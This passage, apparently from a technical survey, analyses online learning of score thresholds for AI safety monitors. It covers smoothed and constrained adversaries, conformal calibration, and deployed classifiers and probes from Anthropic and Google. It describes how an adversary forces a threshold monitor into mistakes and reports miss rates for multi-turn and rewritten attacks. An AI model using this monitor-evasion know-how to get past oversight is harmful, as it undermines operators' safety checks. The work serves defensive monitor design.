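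Arbitrary labels require a different algorithm. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* starts with a simple one that divides the rounds into blocks. At the start of each block, the learner lists one threshold for every gap between past scores, and it runs Hedge on that list until the block ends. New scores can fall inside a gap, where the list has only one threshold. Shorter blocks limit this problem but make the learner restart Hedge more often, and the best block length gives regret of order T^(2/3). A more elaborate version, R-Cover, nests blocks of different lengths. Without knowing μ or σ, it achieves regret of √(dT/σ) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound up to those factors. The logarithmic factor is about 700 for a million messages, so this guarantee is only useful for much longer sequences.

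R-Cover is also impractical for large classes. Voitovych and colleagues' algorithm calls a training oracle once per round. According to Chen and Yu, its regret is of order d√(T/σ). This is worse than R-Cover's by a factor of √d, which makes no difference for a single threshold.

Two papers from November 2026 report the same dependence on σ for learners that output numbers instead of decisions. Chen and Yu study squared error with arbitrary bounded labels. Their learner extends the method that Ben-David and colleagues used for finite Littlestone dimension. It runs Hedge over a set of experts. Each expert predicts with a function that fits its own past predictions, and corrects itself in a fixed set of rounds. Smoothness limits the number of corrections to about √(dT/σ), and the regret is of the same order. The smoothness condition only has to hold given past scores, so past labels may contain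 information about the next score. Under this weaker condition, they give an example where the function that best fits the past has an error proportional to T.

They also find that regret grows only logarithmically with T for linear predictions from a single number. This doesn't hold for thresholds, because the hidden-midpoint adversary forces on the order of √(T/σ) mistakes there.

Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study a learner that reports a probability for each label. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred, which can be extremely large for a confident error. They assume that labels are drawn at random from some fixed rule in the class, so harmful and harmless messages can share a score. For classes whose complexity is of order d, the regret is of order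 √(dT/σ), and an oblivious adversary can force this much. Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty earlier showed that when the learner knows μ, regret of order d is achievable, up to logarithmic factors, even with arbitrary labels.

### A single threshold on a stored score

For one threshold on a float32 score, finite precision alone gives a guarantee about as good as the smoothed bound, with no assumption about where the scores come from. Over a million rounds, Hedge on all the float32 thresholds has a regret of at most 3,200, while the smoothed bound at σ = 10⁻⁶ is 3,730. The smoothed bound is lower only if σ is above about 0.001, and even at σ = 0.01 it is about 3,050. With float64 scores, the bound for Hedge rises to 4,600, so the smoothed bound is lower at σ = 10⁻⁶.

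The penalty for not knowing μ also disappears. The hidden-midpoint adversary needs about 10,000 successive halvings to cause 5,000 mistakes, but float32 scores allow only about 30.

The penalty can still matter for a monitor that only ranks messages against one another, because such a monitor can't use binary search. It can also matter for a monitor that retrains its classifier, because the noise on its inputs may correspond to an extremely small σ.

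## Other limits on the adversary

Other assumptions, some stronger and some weaker than the density limit σ, also rule out the midpoint strategy. For thresholds, theorists have determined exactly which restrictions on the adversary allow learning.

### Independent scores, arbitrary labels

A *hybrid adversary* chooses every label but not the scores, which are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Lazaric and Munos introduced the model in 2009, and *Online Learning* includes it in a general framework for restricted adversaries. The model suits a monitor whose traffic is steady but whose reviewers disagree or whose content policy keeps changing.

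Finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret in this model. Rakhlin and colleagues conclude, in the full version of *Online Learning*, that the difficulty depends on how the scores arise, regardless of how the adversary picks the labels. The coin-toss theorem from the noise model shows why. Each message gets a random sign, and each threshold's sum adds the signs of the messages it gets wrong. The regret is at most twice the expected value of the largest sum. Changing a message's label swaps which thresholds get it wrong, which only reverses the message's sign, apart from a term that is the same for every threshold. Because the label is chosen before the coin is tossed, the reversed sign is still equally likely to be plus or minus, so the bound doesn't depend on the labels.

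The remaining quantity is easy to compute for thresholds. If the scores are sorted from highest to lowest, each threshold flags the first k scores for some k, and its sum is the position of a random walk after k steps. The highest position in T steps averages about √(2T/π), or 800 for a million messages. Some learner that knows the distribution therefore has a regret of at most about 1,600, compared with the earlier bound of 2,640 from Hedge. The theorem proves that this learner exists but doesn't construct it. Coin-toss labels force a regret of about 800.

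A learner that doesn't know the distribution can use the earlier block method, which runs Hedge on a list of thresholds, one for each gap between past scores. Here each block is as long as all the earlier blocks combined, so n new scores follow n old ones. The best threshold can outperform those on the list only on new scores that fall in the same gap as it does.

Sorting all 2n scores, old and new, lets us bound how many new scores fall in one gap between old ones. Any m neighbours in the sorted list are all new with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, so the longest run of new scores has an average length of at most log₂(2n) + 1. Even in the last block of a million-message sequence, the fullest gap receives only about 21 scores on average. Adding up the blocks gives a regret of at most about 6,100. A smoothed adversary can cause this kind of learner more regret, because its new scores may come from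 a different distribution and concentrate in one gap.

The same method works for any class of VC dimension d. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, such a class can label n cases in at most (en/d)ᵈ ways. The length of Hedge's list therefore grows only polynomially with n, and the regret bound depends on the logarithm of that length.

### The exact condition for thresholds

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, let the adversary pick each round's distribution from a fixed family. This is the worst case if the family contains every distribution, and the hybrid model if it contains only one. They call a family *learnable* for a class of rules if some learner's average regret per message tends to zero against every adversary restricted to that family.

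For thresholds, they prove that a family is learnable exactly when there are a base measure μ and a function ρ, with ρ(x) tending to 0 as x does, such that

$$P(I)\;\le\;\rho(\mu(I))$$

for every distribution P in the family and every interval I of scores. Ordinary σ-smoothness is the case ρ(x) = x/σ, with the limit applied to all sets of scores. The new condition is weaker in two ways. The function ρ may fall to zero as slowly as it likes, and only intervals matter, because two thresholds disagree exactly on the scores between them.

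Their proof uses an equivalent form that is easier to check. For every ε above 0, there must be a finite list of cut points such that no distribution in the family puts probability more than ε strictly between two neighbouring cut points. The cut points themselves may have any probability.

For an example that passes, suppose a user can aim at any score c between 0 and 0.5 and lands at c + u²/2, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The user lands within 0.00005 of c with probability 1%. The density is unbounded near c, so the distribution isn't σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution for any σ. But an interval of width w has probability at most √(2w), which shrinks to zero with w. If cut points are 0.00005 apart, the probability of landing between two neighbouring ones is at most 1%.

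The bounds for this family are almost as good as those under smoothness. If a threshold fits the labels, the halfway learner's expected number of mistakes in a million messages is at most about 43. With arbitrary labels, Hedge on a fine grid has regret of at most about 3,780.

Requiring the noise to be uniform fails if the adversary can also choose any positive width for it. Each distribution is σ-smooth for some σ, but no single σ covers them all. The adversary can put all the probability on any interval, however narrow, so no finite list of cut points is enough. An operator who relies on noise therefore needs a lower limit on its width.

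A family can also fail even if it leaves most of the range unused. Suppose the adversary may present only the scores 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. For any finite list of cut points, infinitely many of these scores lie between the largest cut point below 1 and 1. A finite list of allowed scores passes, because every score on it can be a cut point.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the k cells between neighbouring cut points each have probability at most ε. The learner can run Hedge on just the roughly 2k thresholds at or just above the cut points. The best threshold can beat these only on scores inside its own cell, which make up about a fraction ε of the total. The average regret is therefore eventually at most about ε, and the learner can repeat the procedure with smaller and smaller ε.

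If the condition fails for some ε, the adversary can find as many disjoint intervals as it likes and can give any one of them probability ε. It then plays the midpoint strategy with intervals in place of exact scores. It hits its chosen interval in about a fraction ε of the rounds, so the errors grow in proportion to T.

The same families are learnable against oblivious and adaptive adversaries. The cut points limit the probability of each cell in every round, whatever happened earlier, so the limit also applies to adaptive adversaries. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that some other classes of VC dimension 1 are strictly harder to learn against adaptive adversaries than against oblivious ones.

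The result extends to linear rules, such as a probe that retrains its weights along with its threshold. The same μ and ρ must then limit the probability of every slab between two parallel planes, which is the threshold condition applied to every score the probe could compute. Here too, learnability against an oblivious adversary is equivalent to learnability against an adaptive one, although the rates may differ.

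### One learner for every learnable family

A learner doesn't need to know which family it faces. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that when some threshold fits the labels, a very simple rule succeeds on every learnable family. For a monitor, one version of this rule flags everything that scores above the highest harmless score so far.

Its errors are all false alarms, and each one raises the highest harmless score. Either the new score lies in the same cell as the old one, which happens with probability at most ε in each round, or it moves on to a later cell or cut point. With k cells, it can move on at most 2k + 1 times. The expected number of false alarms is therefore at most

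$$\varepsilon T+2k+1.$$

This holds for every ε at once, and the learner doesn't need to know ε or the cut points. A learner that does know the cut points can use binary search on them, which replaces 2k + 1 with about log₂(2k) + 2.

For scores that are σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution, with σ = 0.01 and a million messages, the simple rule makes at most about 20,000 false alarms, whereas the halfway learner makes at most 29 errors. The attack described earlier forces the simple rule to make about 5,000 false alarms. A mirror-image rule, which flags only scores at or above the lowest harmful one so far, has the same kind of guarantee, but all its errors are misses.

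For linear rules, Blanchard and Kpotufe use a different universal learner. It finds the region where every surviving rule flags cases and the region where every surviving rule passes them, then gives a new case the label of the nearer region. On a line, once both labels have appeared, this learner is the same as the halfway learner. The halfway learner therefore also succeeds on every learnable family, even when μ is far from uniform and the midpoint divides the gap poorly.

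Arbitrary labels require a more elaborate learner. Blanchard and Kpotufe run Hedge over a huge set of experts. Each expert has at most √T update rounds, fixed in advance, and uses the score from its latest update as its threshold. One of them comes close to the best threshold. The regret bound grows at least as fast as T^(3/4), so the result mainly shows that learning is possible.

### If the scoring function can change

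The interval condition depends on how a particular classifier orders the messages. A replacement classifier may order them differently, so a distribution spread thinly over the old scores may be concentrated in a short interval of the new ones.

For example, suppose the adversary chooses a whole number n and draws the score at random from the odd multiples of 1/2ⁿ. This family passes the test because, with cut points at the multiples of 1/256, no distribution puts more than 1/256 of its probability strictly between neighbouring cut points. Now suppose a second classifier gives the same messages the score 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Because the adversary chooses n, it can present any of the scores 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which is the earlier family that fails the test.

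In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) identify the condition that prevents this. A family of distributions over messages is *generalized smooth* if P(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every distribution P in the family and every measurable set A of messages, not just for intervals of one score. They prove that a family is generalized smooth if and only if every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under it.

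Generalized smoothness is necessary even for thresholds to be learnable under every possible ordering of the messages. Learnable here means only that, on labels that fit some rule, the learner's error rate tends to zero, at any speed, which may depend on the adversary. Generalized smoothness also gives explicit regret bounds for every class of finite VC dimension. An operator who keeps one scoring function needs only the weaker interval condition.

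Blanchard and colleagues measure a family by its *fragmentation number* N(ε), the largest number of disjoint sets that can each receive probability at least ε from some distribution in the family. A family satisfies generalized smoothness exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε. For the user who lands at c + u²/2, N(0.01) is about 10,000. In the example with two classifiers, it is infinite, because each n has its own set of messages, disjoint from the others, and some distribution in the family gives that set probability 1.

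If the learner knows the family, its regret for a class of VC dimension d is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\,\ln\big(T\,N(\varepsilon)\big)}+\varepsilon T$$

for whichever ε makes this smallest. Blanchard and colleagues also show that training on past data and R-Cover, the nested-block algorithm described earlier, succeed without knowing the family. Under a mild regularity condition on ρ, though, their bounds grow in proportion to N(ε) itself instead of the square root of its logarithm. This resembles the cost of not knowing the base measure for σ-smooth scores.

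### Knowing or choosing the order

The learner can also benefit from seeing all n scores in advance. If a threshold fits the labels, halving then makes at most ⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋ mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* shows that an adversary can force that many mistakes by announcing the scores level by level down the Littlestone tree.

Exactly one score on each level falls strictly between the highest harmless and the lowest harmful score so far, and the adversary can force a mistake on it. Earlier labels settle the other scores on that level. The adversary therefore forces one mistake in the first round, one in the next two, and one in the next four, for a total of 19 in a million rounds. Without the announcement, it could skip the settled scores and force a mistake in every round.

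The paper proves that when the scores are known in advance, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow at only three rates: it is n if the VC dimension is infinite, of order log n if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and bounded by a constant if both are finite. Thresholds on a continuum are in the logarithmic case. With arbitrary labels, the regret for a class of VC dimension d is between order √(dn) and order √(dn log n).

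If the learner can also choose the order, it never has to make more than one mistake, as described earlier. Devulapalli and Hanneke prove that if a learner that chooses each case as it goes can guarantee at most one mistake, so can a learner that fixes the whole order in advance. For thresholds, the learner can do this by sorting the messages by score. If it works down from the highest score, any mistake will be a false alarm, and if it works up from the lowest, any mistake will be a miss.

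Choosing the order of the examples helps the learner less when the rule is more complex. Learning a monitor that flags only a middle band of scores can take up to two mistakes, one at each end of the band. For linear rules in the plane, Devulapalli and Hanneke construct eight points on which an adversary can force at least four mistakes, even though the learner chooses the order.

Letting the learner choose the order of the messages hardly helps when the labels are arbitrary. The regret is still at least of order √(dT), and the best known upper bound is of order √(dT ln T). For example, if every message has the same score and the labels behave like coin tosses, all orders are equivalent.

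### A weaker benchmark

The remaining approach leaves the adversary unrestricted and makes the comparison easier for the learner. It uses the benchmark from Montasser and colleagues that also charges a threshold for messages scoring within γ of it. In symbols, the benchmark is

$$\mathrm{OPT}_\gamma=\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\max_{|z-s_t|\le\gamma}\mathbf 1\big[\mathbf 1[z\ge\theta]\ne y_t\big].$$

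The learner pays only for its real errors.

The guarantee follows from rounding. If a threshold labels every score within γ of the message correctly, it also labels the nearest grid point correctly, provided that point is within γ. The best threshold on the rounded scores therefore makes at most OPT_γ errors, and Hedge can compete with it. For a general class of VC dimension d, the number of expected mistakes beyond OPT_γ is at most

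$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln\frac{eN}{d}},$$

where N is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the space of inputs. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

For thresholds, N is about 1/(2γ), and running Hedge directly on the rounded scores gives slightly smaller bounds than the general formula. For a million messages, the bound rises from the earlier 1,400 at γ = 0.01 to about 2,560 at γ = 10⁻⁶ and 3,670 at γ = 10⁻¹².

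These figures don't measure how many messages the monitor gets wrong. In the coin-toss version of the midpoint strategy, some threshold fits every label, yet any learner makes an expected 500,000 errors in a million rounds. At γ = 0.01, all but the first few scores lie within γ of that threshold, so the benchmark counts nearly all of those messages as errors for it. A threshold further away does better because it gives all these messages the same label and gets about half of them right. OPT_γ is therefore just under 500,000, and the learner has almost no regret despite its 500,000 expected errors.

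Montasser and colleagues also study a benchmark based on Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. Under this benchmark, a rule makes an error on a message unless it correctly labels clearly more than half of the message's noisy copies. For thresholds, this again produces a band. With τ = 0.05 and a requirement that more than 55% of copies be labeled correctly, the band extends 0.0063 on each side of the threshold.

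Methods for smoothed adversaries lead to another benchmark, which measures each threshold by its average error over the noisy copies. If all messages score 0.01 away from the threshold, on the correct side, this benchmark gives the threshold an error rate of about 42%, while the band of 0.0063 counts no errors. The band is therefore the stricter benchmark in this case.

### Comparing the models

The table gives growth rates for a single threshold on a continuous score and omits constant factors. In the rows for families of distributions, k is the number of cells that leave at most ε between neighbouring cut points.

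| Model | Restriction | What the learner must know | Mistakes if a threshold fits | Regret with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid adversary | Scores are independent draws from one distribution | Nothing | log T | √(T log T) |
| σ-smooth, known base measure | No set gets more than 1/σ times its base probability | The base measure | log(T/σ) | √(T log(T/σ)) |
| σ-smooth, unknown base measure | Same | Nothing | √(T/σ), up to logarithms | √(T/σ), up to logarithms |
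| Learnable family, known | Little probability in short intervals | The cut points | εT + log k | εT + √(T log k) |
| Learnable family, unknown | Same | Nothing | εT + k | Slower than T |
| Announced scores | The adversary fixes all scores before the first decision | All the scores | log T | √(T log T) |
| Learner's own order | The adversary fixes the set of messages but not their order | All the scores | 1 | √(T log T) |
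| Weaker benchmark | None | γ | log(1/γ), if no score is within γ of the threshold | √(T log(1/γ)), measured against OPT_γ |

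## Whether monitors in use meet the assumptions

In nearly all the models so far, the learner moves its threshold after each label. For most of the monitors that researchers and AI companies described in 2025 and 2026, an operator instead sets the threshold before deployment, using a batch of examples. The monitors' error rates then depend on how closely later traffic resembles those examples.

### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

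Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor that checks a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. After each step, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The risk score is one minus that probability. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the risk score exceeds θ, so whether an answer is flagged depends only on its highest score.

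To set θ, the operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate ε and collects n safe answers. Let R̂(θ) be the share of these answers whose highest score exceeds θ. *Conformal risk control*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and others published in 2022, picks the smallest θ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\theta)+\frac{1}{n+1}\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

With 999 safe answers and ε = 5%, the rule allows at most 49 false alarms, so the threshold is the 50th-highest of the 999 peak scores. A new safe answer triggers an alarm only if its peak is among the top 50 of all 1,000. If all 1,000 ranks are equally likely for the new answer, the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or exactly 5%.

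This 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 999 answers, the true false-alarm rate will typically be between 3.6% and 6.4%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that replaces R̂(θ) with an upper confidence bound, so that the rate stays below ε for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets. The stricter threshold catches fewer unsafe answers.

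They compared both versions with the e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that fits a separate statistical model for each step. The first test used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and counted wrong solutions as "unsafe". Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both threshold monitors kept false alarms within the target. On average, they raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, much earlier than the e-valuator, but the e-valuator caught more wrong solutions.

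The other two tests used harmful content. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the verifier had been fine-tuned on examples from the same dataset, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where the verifier was the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard, they caught less than 80%. The choice of verifier also mattered on MATH. At a target of 30% false alarms, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions with a dedicated verifier, but only about half with Mistral's own token probabilities.

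The same method can limit misses instead if the operator uses harmful examples rather than safe ones. To guarantee an average miss rate of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 harmful examples, and with exactly 999 the threshold must be set to flag all of them. On MATH, keeping the miss rate low produced a correspondingly large number of false alarms.

### Where the guarantee needs exchangeable data

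The proof requires the new answer to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That holds if the calibration answers and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but messages that react to the monitor generally aren't, because the later ones depend on a threshold the operator computed from the earlier ones.

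Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor's threshold to miss 5% of harmful traffic. Nine-tenths of that traffic is easy to recognize, and the monitor misses 1% of it. The other tenth is hard to recognize, and the monitor misses 41% of it, which brings the average to 5%. If the people sending the easy kind give up after being blocked, the hard kind might grow to half of all harmful traffic. The monitor would then miss 21%, although neither the verifier nor the threshold has changed.

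Rates can shift this much without anyone reacting to the monitor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and on 26.05% of those in a harder one.

### How two companies set their thresholds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses, so one extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of misses. They explain that attacks are rare and that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts.

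The validation data contained only short prompts, and the test data differed from it on purpose. At the threshold chosen this way, the probe selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. A simpler probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones. These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

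Anthropic's method sets its main threshold using real chats, without harmful examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of such chats. In one two-stage system, they set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial.

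A threshold set at a 0.1% refusal rate is the 99.9th percentile of ordinary scores. It controls how often the monitor interrupts people, but its miss rate has to be measured separately. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines probes on AI agents, also distinguishes a monitor's validity in deployment from how well its scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

The results on forced mistakes would apply to these monitors only if an operator let them adjust their thresholds after each label. A well-known method does this with a guarantee for every possible sequence.

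### Holding an error rate on any sequence

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced *adaptive conformal inference* in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, such as a range that should contain tomorrow's market volatility 90% of the time. After each outcome, the method slightly widens the next set if the last one missed the outcome and narrows it if the last one contained it. In tests on stock prices, the sets contained the outcome close to 90% of the time through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

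Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study a version that moves a threshold directly. For a monitor that should flag a share α of harmless messages, the update after each harmless message is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where e_t is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is a fixed step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095, and a harmless message that passes lowers it by 0.0005.

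The guarantee holds wherever the messages come from, even if an adversary chooses them. If θ rises above 1, the monitor flags nothing, so the next update lowers it. If θ falls to 0 or below, the monitor flags everything, so the next update raises it. The threshold therefore always stays within one step of the range from 0 to 1. Its net change is η times the sum of all the (e_t − α), so the absolute value of that sum is at most (1 + η)/η, which is 101 for η = 0.01. In a million harmless messages, the number of false alarms will be between 49,899 and 50,101.

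This is consistent with the earlier result that an adversary can force any learner to err in half of all rounds. In the coin-toss version of the midpoint strategy, about 500,000 of a million messages are harmless. The update holds false alarms at 5% of these, or about 25,000. Because the monitor can't predict the coin tosses that set the labels, it flags harmful messages at the same rate as harmless ones. It catches about 25,000 harmful messages and misses about 475,000. Together with the false alarms, that makes about 500,000 errors, even though some threshold classifies the whole sequence perfectly.

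The update can control the false-alarm rate because the monitor can always rule out false alarms by flagging nothing. It could instead control the miss rate, because flagging everything rules out misses. No setting rules out both kinds of error, so the method can't hold the total error rate at a chosen level.

A correct long-run rate guarantees little by itself. A monitor that ignores the scores and flags a random 5% of messages has a false-alarm rate of 5%. This amounts to hedging between extreme thresholds, which Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) describe as uninformative in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. One remedy is to require the correct rate separately for each threshold value, over the rounds in which the learner used it. They show that, under mild smoothness assumptions, this is equivalent to low regret on each of those groups of rounds.

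Their regret uses the *pinball loss*, which is the distance between the threshold and the score, weighted differently depending on which is higher. Low regret in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee the right rate either. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which every score equals the same number S, and the learner sets its threshold at S + 1/√t in round t. The distance shrinks quickly enough that regret grows only like √T. But the threshold is always above the score, so the learner never flags a message, and its false-alarm rate stays at 0 instead of approaching 5%. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows more generally that neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

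A very tight rate guarantee also makes the threshold less accurate on ordinary traffic. Suppose the messages are independent draws and the operator knows the threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Over a million harmless messages, the number of false alarms at that threshold would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 218. The update with η = 0.01 keeps the count within 101 of its target, so it has to keep moving away from the correct threshold to cancel out chance variation.

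Gui and colleagues work out how much a guarantee that holds on every sequence worsens a learner's performance on independent draws. If the guarantee allows the observed rate to differ from its target by an amount of order 1/√T over T rounds, a learner can satisfy it and still do about as well on independent draws as a method designed for them. If the tolerance shrinks faster, like T^(−β) with β above 1/2, the learner must disagree with an ideal threshold in at least order T^β rounds.

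### Smooth messages give smooth scores

The smoothed bounds take the score as given, but a monitor's users choose messages. Fortunately, smoothness carries over from one to the other. Suppose a message x comes from a distribution P that is σ-smooth with respect to a base measure μ on messages. For any set B of scores, let A be the set of messages whose score is in B. Then

$$\Pr[s(x)\in B]=P(A)\le\frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma},$$

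and μ(A) is the probability that a message drawn from μ has a score in B. So the scores are σ-smooth with respect to the distribution of scores that μ produces. The proof works for any scoring function, however irregular, as long as these probabilities are defined.

If μ is the distribution of past traffic, the base measure for the scores is the distribution of past scores. An operator can estimate it from logs and space the candidate thresholds so that equal shares of past traffic fall between neighboring thresholds. Scores can be much smoother than messages, because many messages share a score. If someone always sends the same text, and that text has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, σ for messages is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the monitor rounds scores to two decimals and 1% of past traffic has the same rounded score as that text, σ for scores is 0.01.

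### What value of σ is plausible?

When a sender deliberately chooses a text, σ can be extremely small at the level of messages. Suppose the base measure gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/10. A text of 100 tokens then has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and ln(1/σ) is about 230. Random variation in wording barely changes ln(1/σ). If the sender picks at random from a million versions that are equally unlikely under the base measure, σ rises to 10⁻⁹⁴ and ln(1/σ) falls only to about 216.

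The bounds from the earlier sections then grow as follows for a million messages, assuming that the learner knows the base measure.

| Length of chosen text | ln(1/σ) | Expected mistakes if a threshold fits, at most | Regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 23 | 55 | 4,300 |
| 100 tokens | 230 | 354 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2,303 | 3,344 | 34,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 23,026 | 33,241 | 107,000 |
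| Any length, float32 score | no assumption | 29 | 3,200 |

The bounds for short texts are useful, since 11,000 is only 1.1% of the messages. Beyond about 217,000 tokens, the regret bound is useless because it exceeds the 500,000 that a learner can guarantee by tossing a coin. Prompts can be longer than that. One of the test sets that Kramár and colleagues used averages more than 900,000 tokens, although much of it is computer code, which is probably more predictable than 1/10 per token.

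For a single threshold, it largely doesn't matter whether monitors in use meet the assumptions, because the float32 bounds hold even if the sender controls every token and are lower than the smoothed bounds in every row.

The smoothness assumption would be more useful if it applied directly to scores rather than to messages. A person who chooses every word of a message may still have little idea whether it will score 0.61 or 0.64. σ could then be around 0.01 for the scores even though it is extremely small for the messages.

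### Scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Many classifiers give nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model assigned its verdict a probability of 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases.

This does not weaken the regret bounds. If half of past traffic scores exactly 1, an adversary that always presents a score of 1 is 0.5-smooth. If an adversary draws only from the 0.2% of past scores that fall in the middle of the range, in proportion to past traffic, σ is 0.002 and ln(1/σ) is only about 6. If the only possible scores were 0 and 1, there would be three threshold rules, and Hedge's regret over a million messages would be at most about 740.

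Even the best threshold may perform poorly. Na found that when the operator allowed only 1% false alarms, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content. Too many harmless messages have the same extreme score as harmful ones, and no threshold can separate messages with equal scores. The empty middle of the score range therefore isn't a margin in the earlier sense, because harmful and harmless messages appear together at the ends.

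Na's own guard outputs its verdict without any written reasoning, and its scores are more spread out. They are also fairly well calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, and a simple rescaling reduced it to 1.5.

The number format can cause some of the piling up. If a monitor stores its scores in bfloat16, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. A monitor can avoid this by storing the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability.

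### Noise that is already in the score

A classifier may score the same message slightly differently on different runs, which resembles the noise model. For example, a guard that writes out its reasoning usually samples some words at random. Na generated the reasoning five times for each case and found that two runs disagreed on the verdict for 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The verdict therefore hardly varies for most messages but jumps from one extreme to the other for a few. Smoothness would require every message's score to spread over a range of values.

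The second source is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on how many requests a server handles together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls the cause of these differences "not stochastic, but numerical".

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor, and measured how much the probabilities that the models assigned to tokens varied. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and about 1% varied by 5 points or more. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

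They attribute this pattern to the last step of the calculation, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores vary by similar amounts everywhere. With two possible answers, a small change in the raw score changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same change has about 250 times as much effect at p = 0.5. A monitor whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1 therefore gets almost no noise from this source.

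The amount of noise also depends on engineering choices. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9 percentage points with 16-bit bfloat16 arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. An operator who made a monitor more reproducible would therefore remove the noise that a smoothed bound relied on.

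Even the larger variations may not satisfy the noise model. Fu and colleagues report ranges and standard deviations, but a score that alternates between two values can have a large range and standard deviation without ever taking the values in between. The variation also comes from other requests on the server, whereas the noise model requires a fresh random draw for each message.

### Noise that the designer adds

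An operator can make the noise model hold for any traffic by adding a fresh, unpredictable random number to each score. But this noise, like any noise on the score, makes even the best threshold in hindsight less accurate.

Suppose a threshold θ* classifies ordinary traffic perfectly on the original scores, and the noise is uniform with total width γ. A message whose score is at distance d from θ* ends up on the wrong side with probability 1/2 − d/γ if d is less than γ/2, and never otherwise. If the original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error rate is γ/4. Noise of width 0.01 therefore causes about 2,500 errors in a million messages, and noise of width 10⁻⁶ causes about one in four million.

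The wider noise lowers the regret bound only from about 3,730 to 3,050, which doesn't make up for the 2,500 extra errors. By these bounds, an operator who adds noise should add very little.

Adding noise to the scores doesn't prevent any errors against a worst-case adversary. A learner that applies a threshold to noisy scores is still a randomized learner, so the coin-toss adversary forces 500,000 expected errors in a million rounds.

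The noise does lower the regret. Without noise, some threshold makes no errors, so the regret is 500,000. With noise of width 10⁻⁶, all but roughly the first 20 messages have original scores so close to θ* that the noise determines which side they fall on. The best threshold on the noisy scores therefore makes nearly 500,000 errors. The monitor makes the same number of errors as before, but its regret falls to about 800, which is below 0.1% per message.

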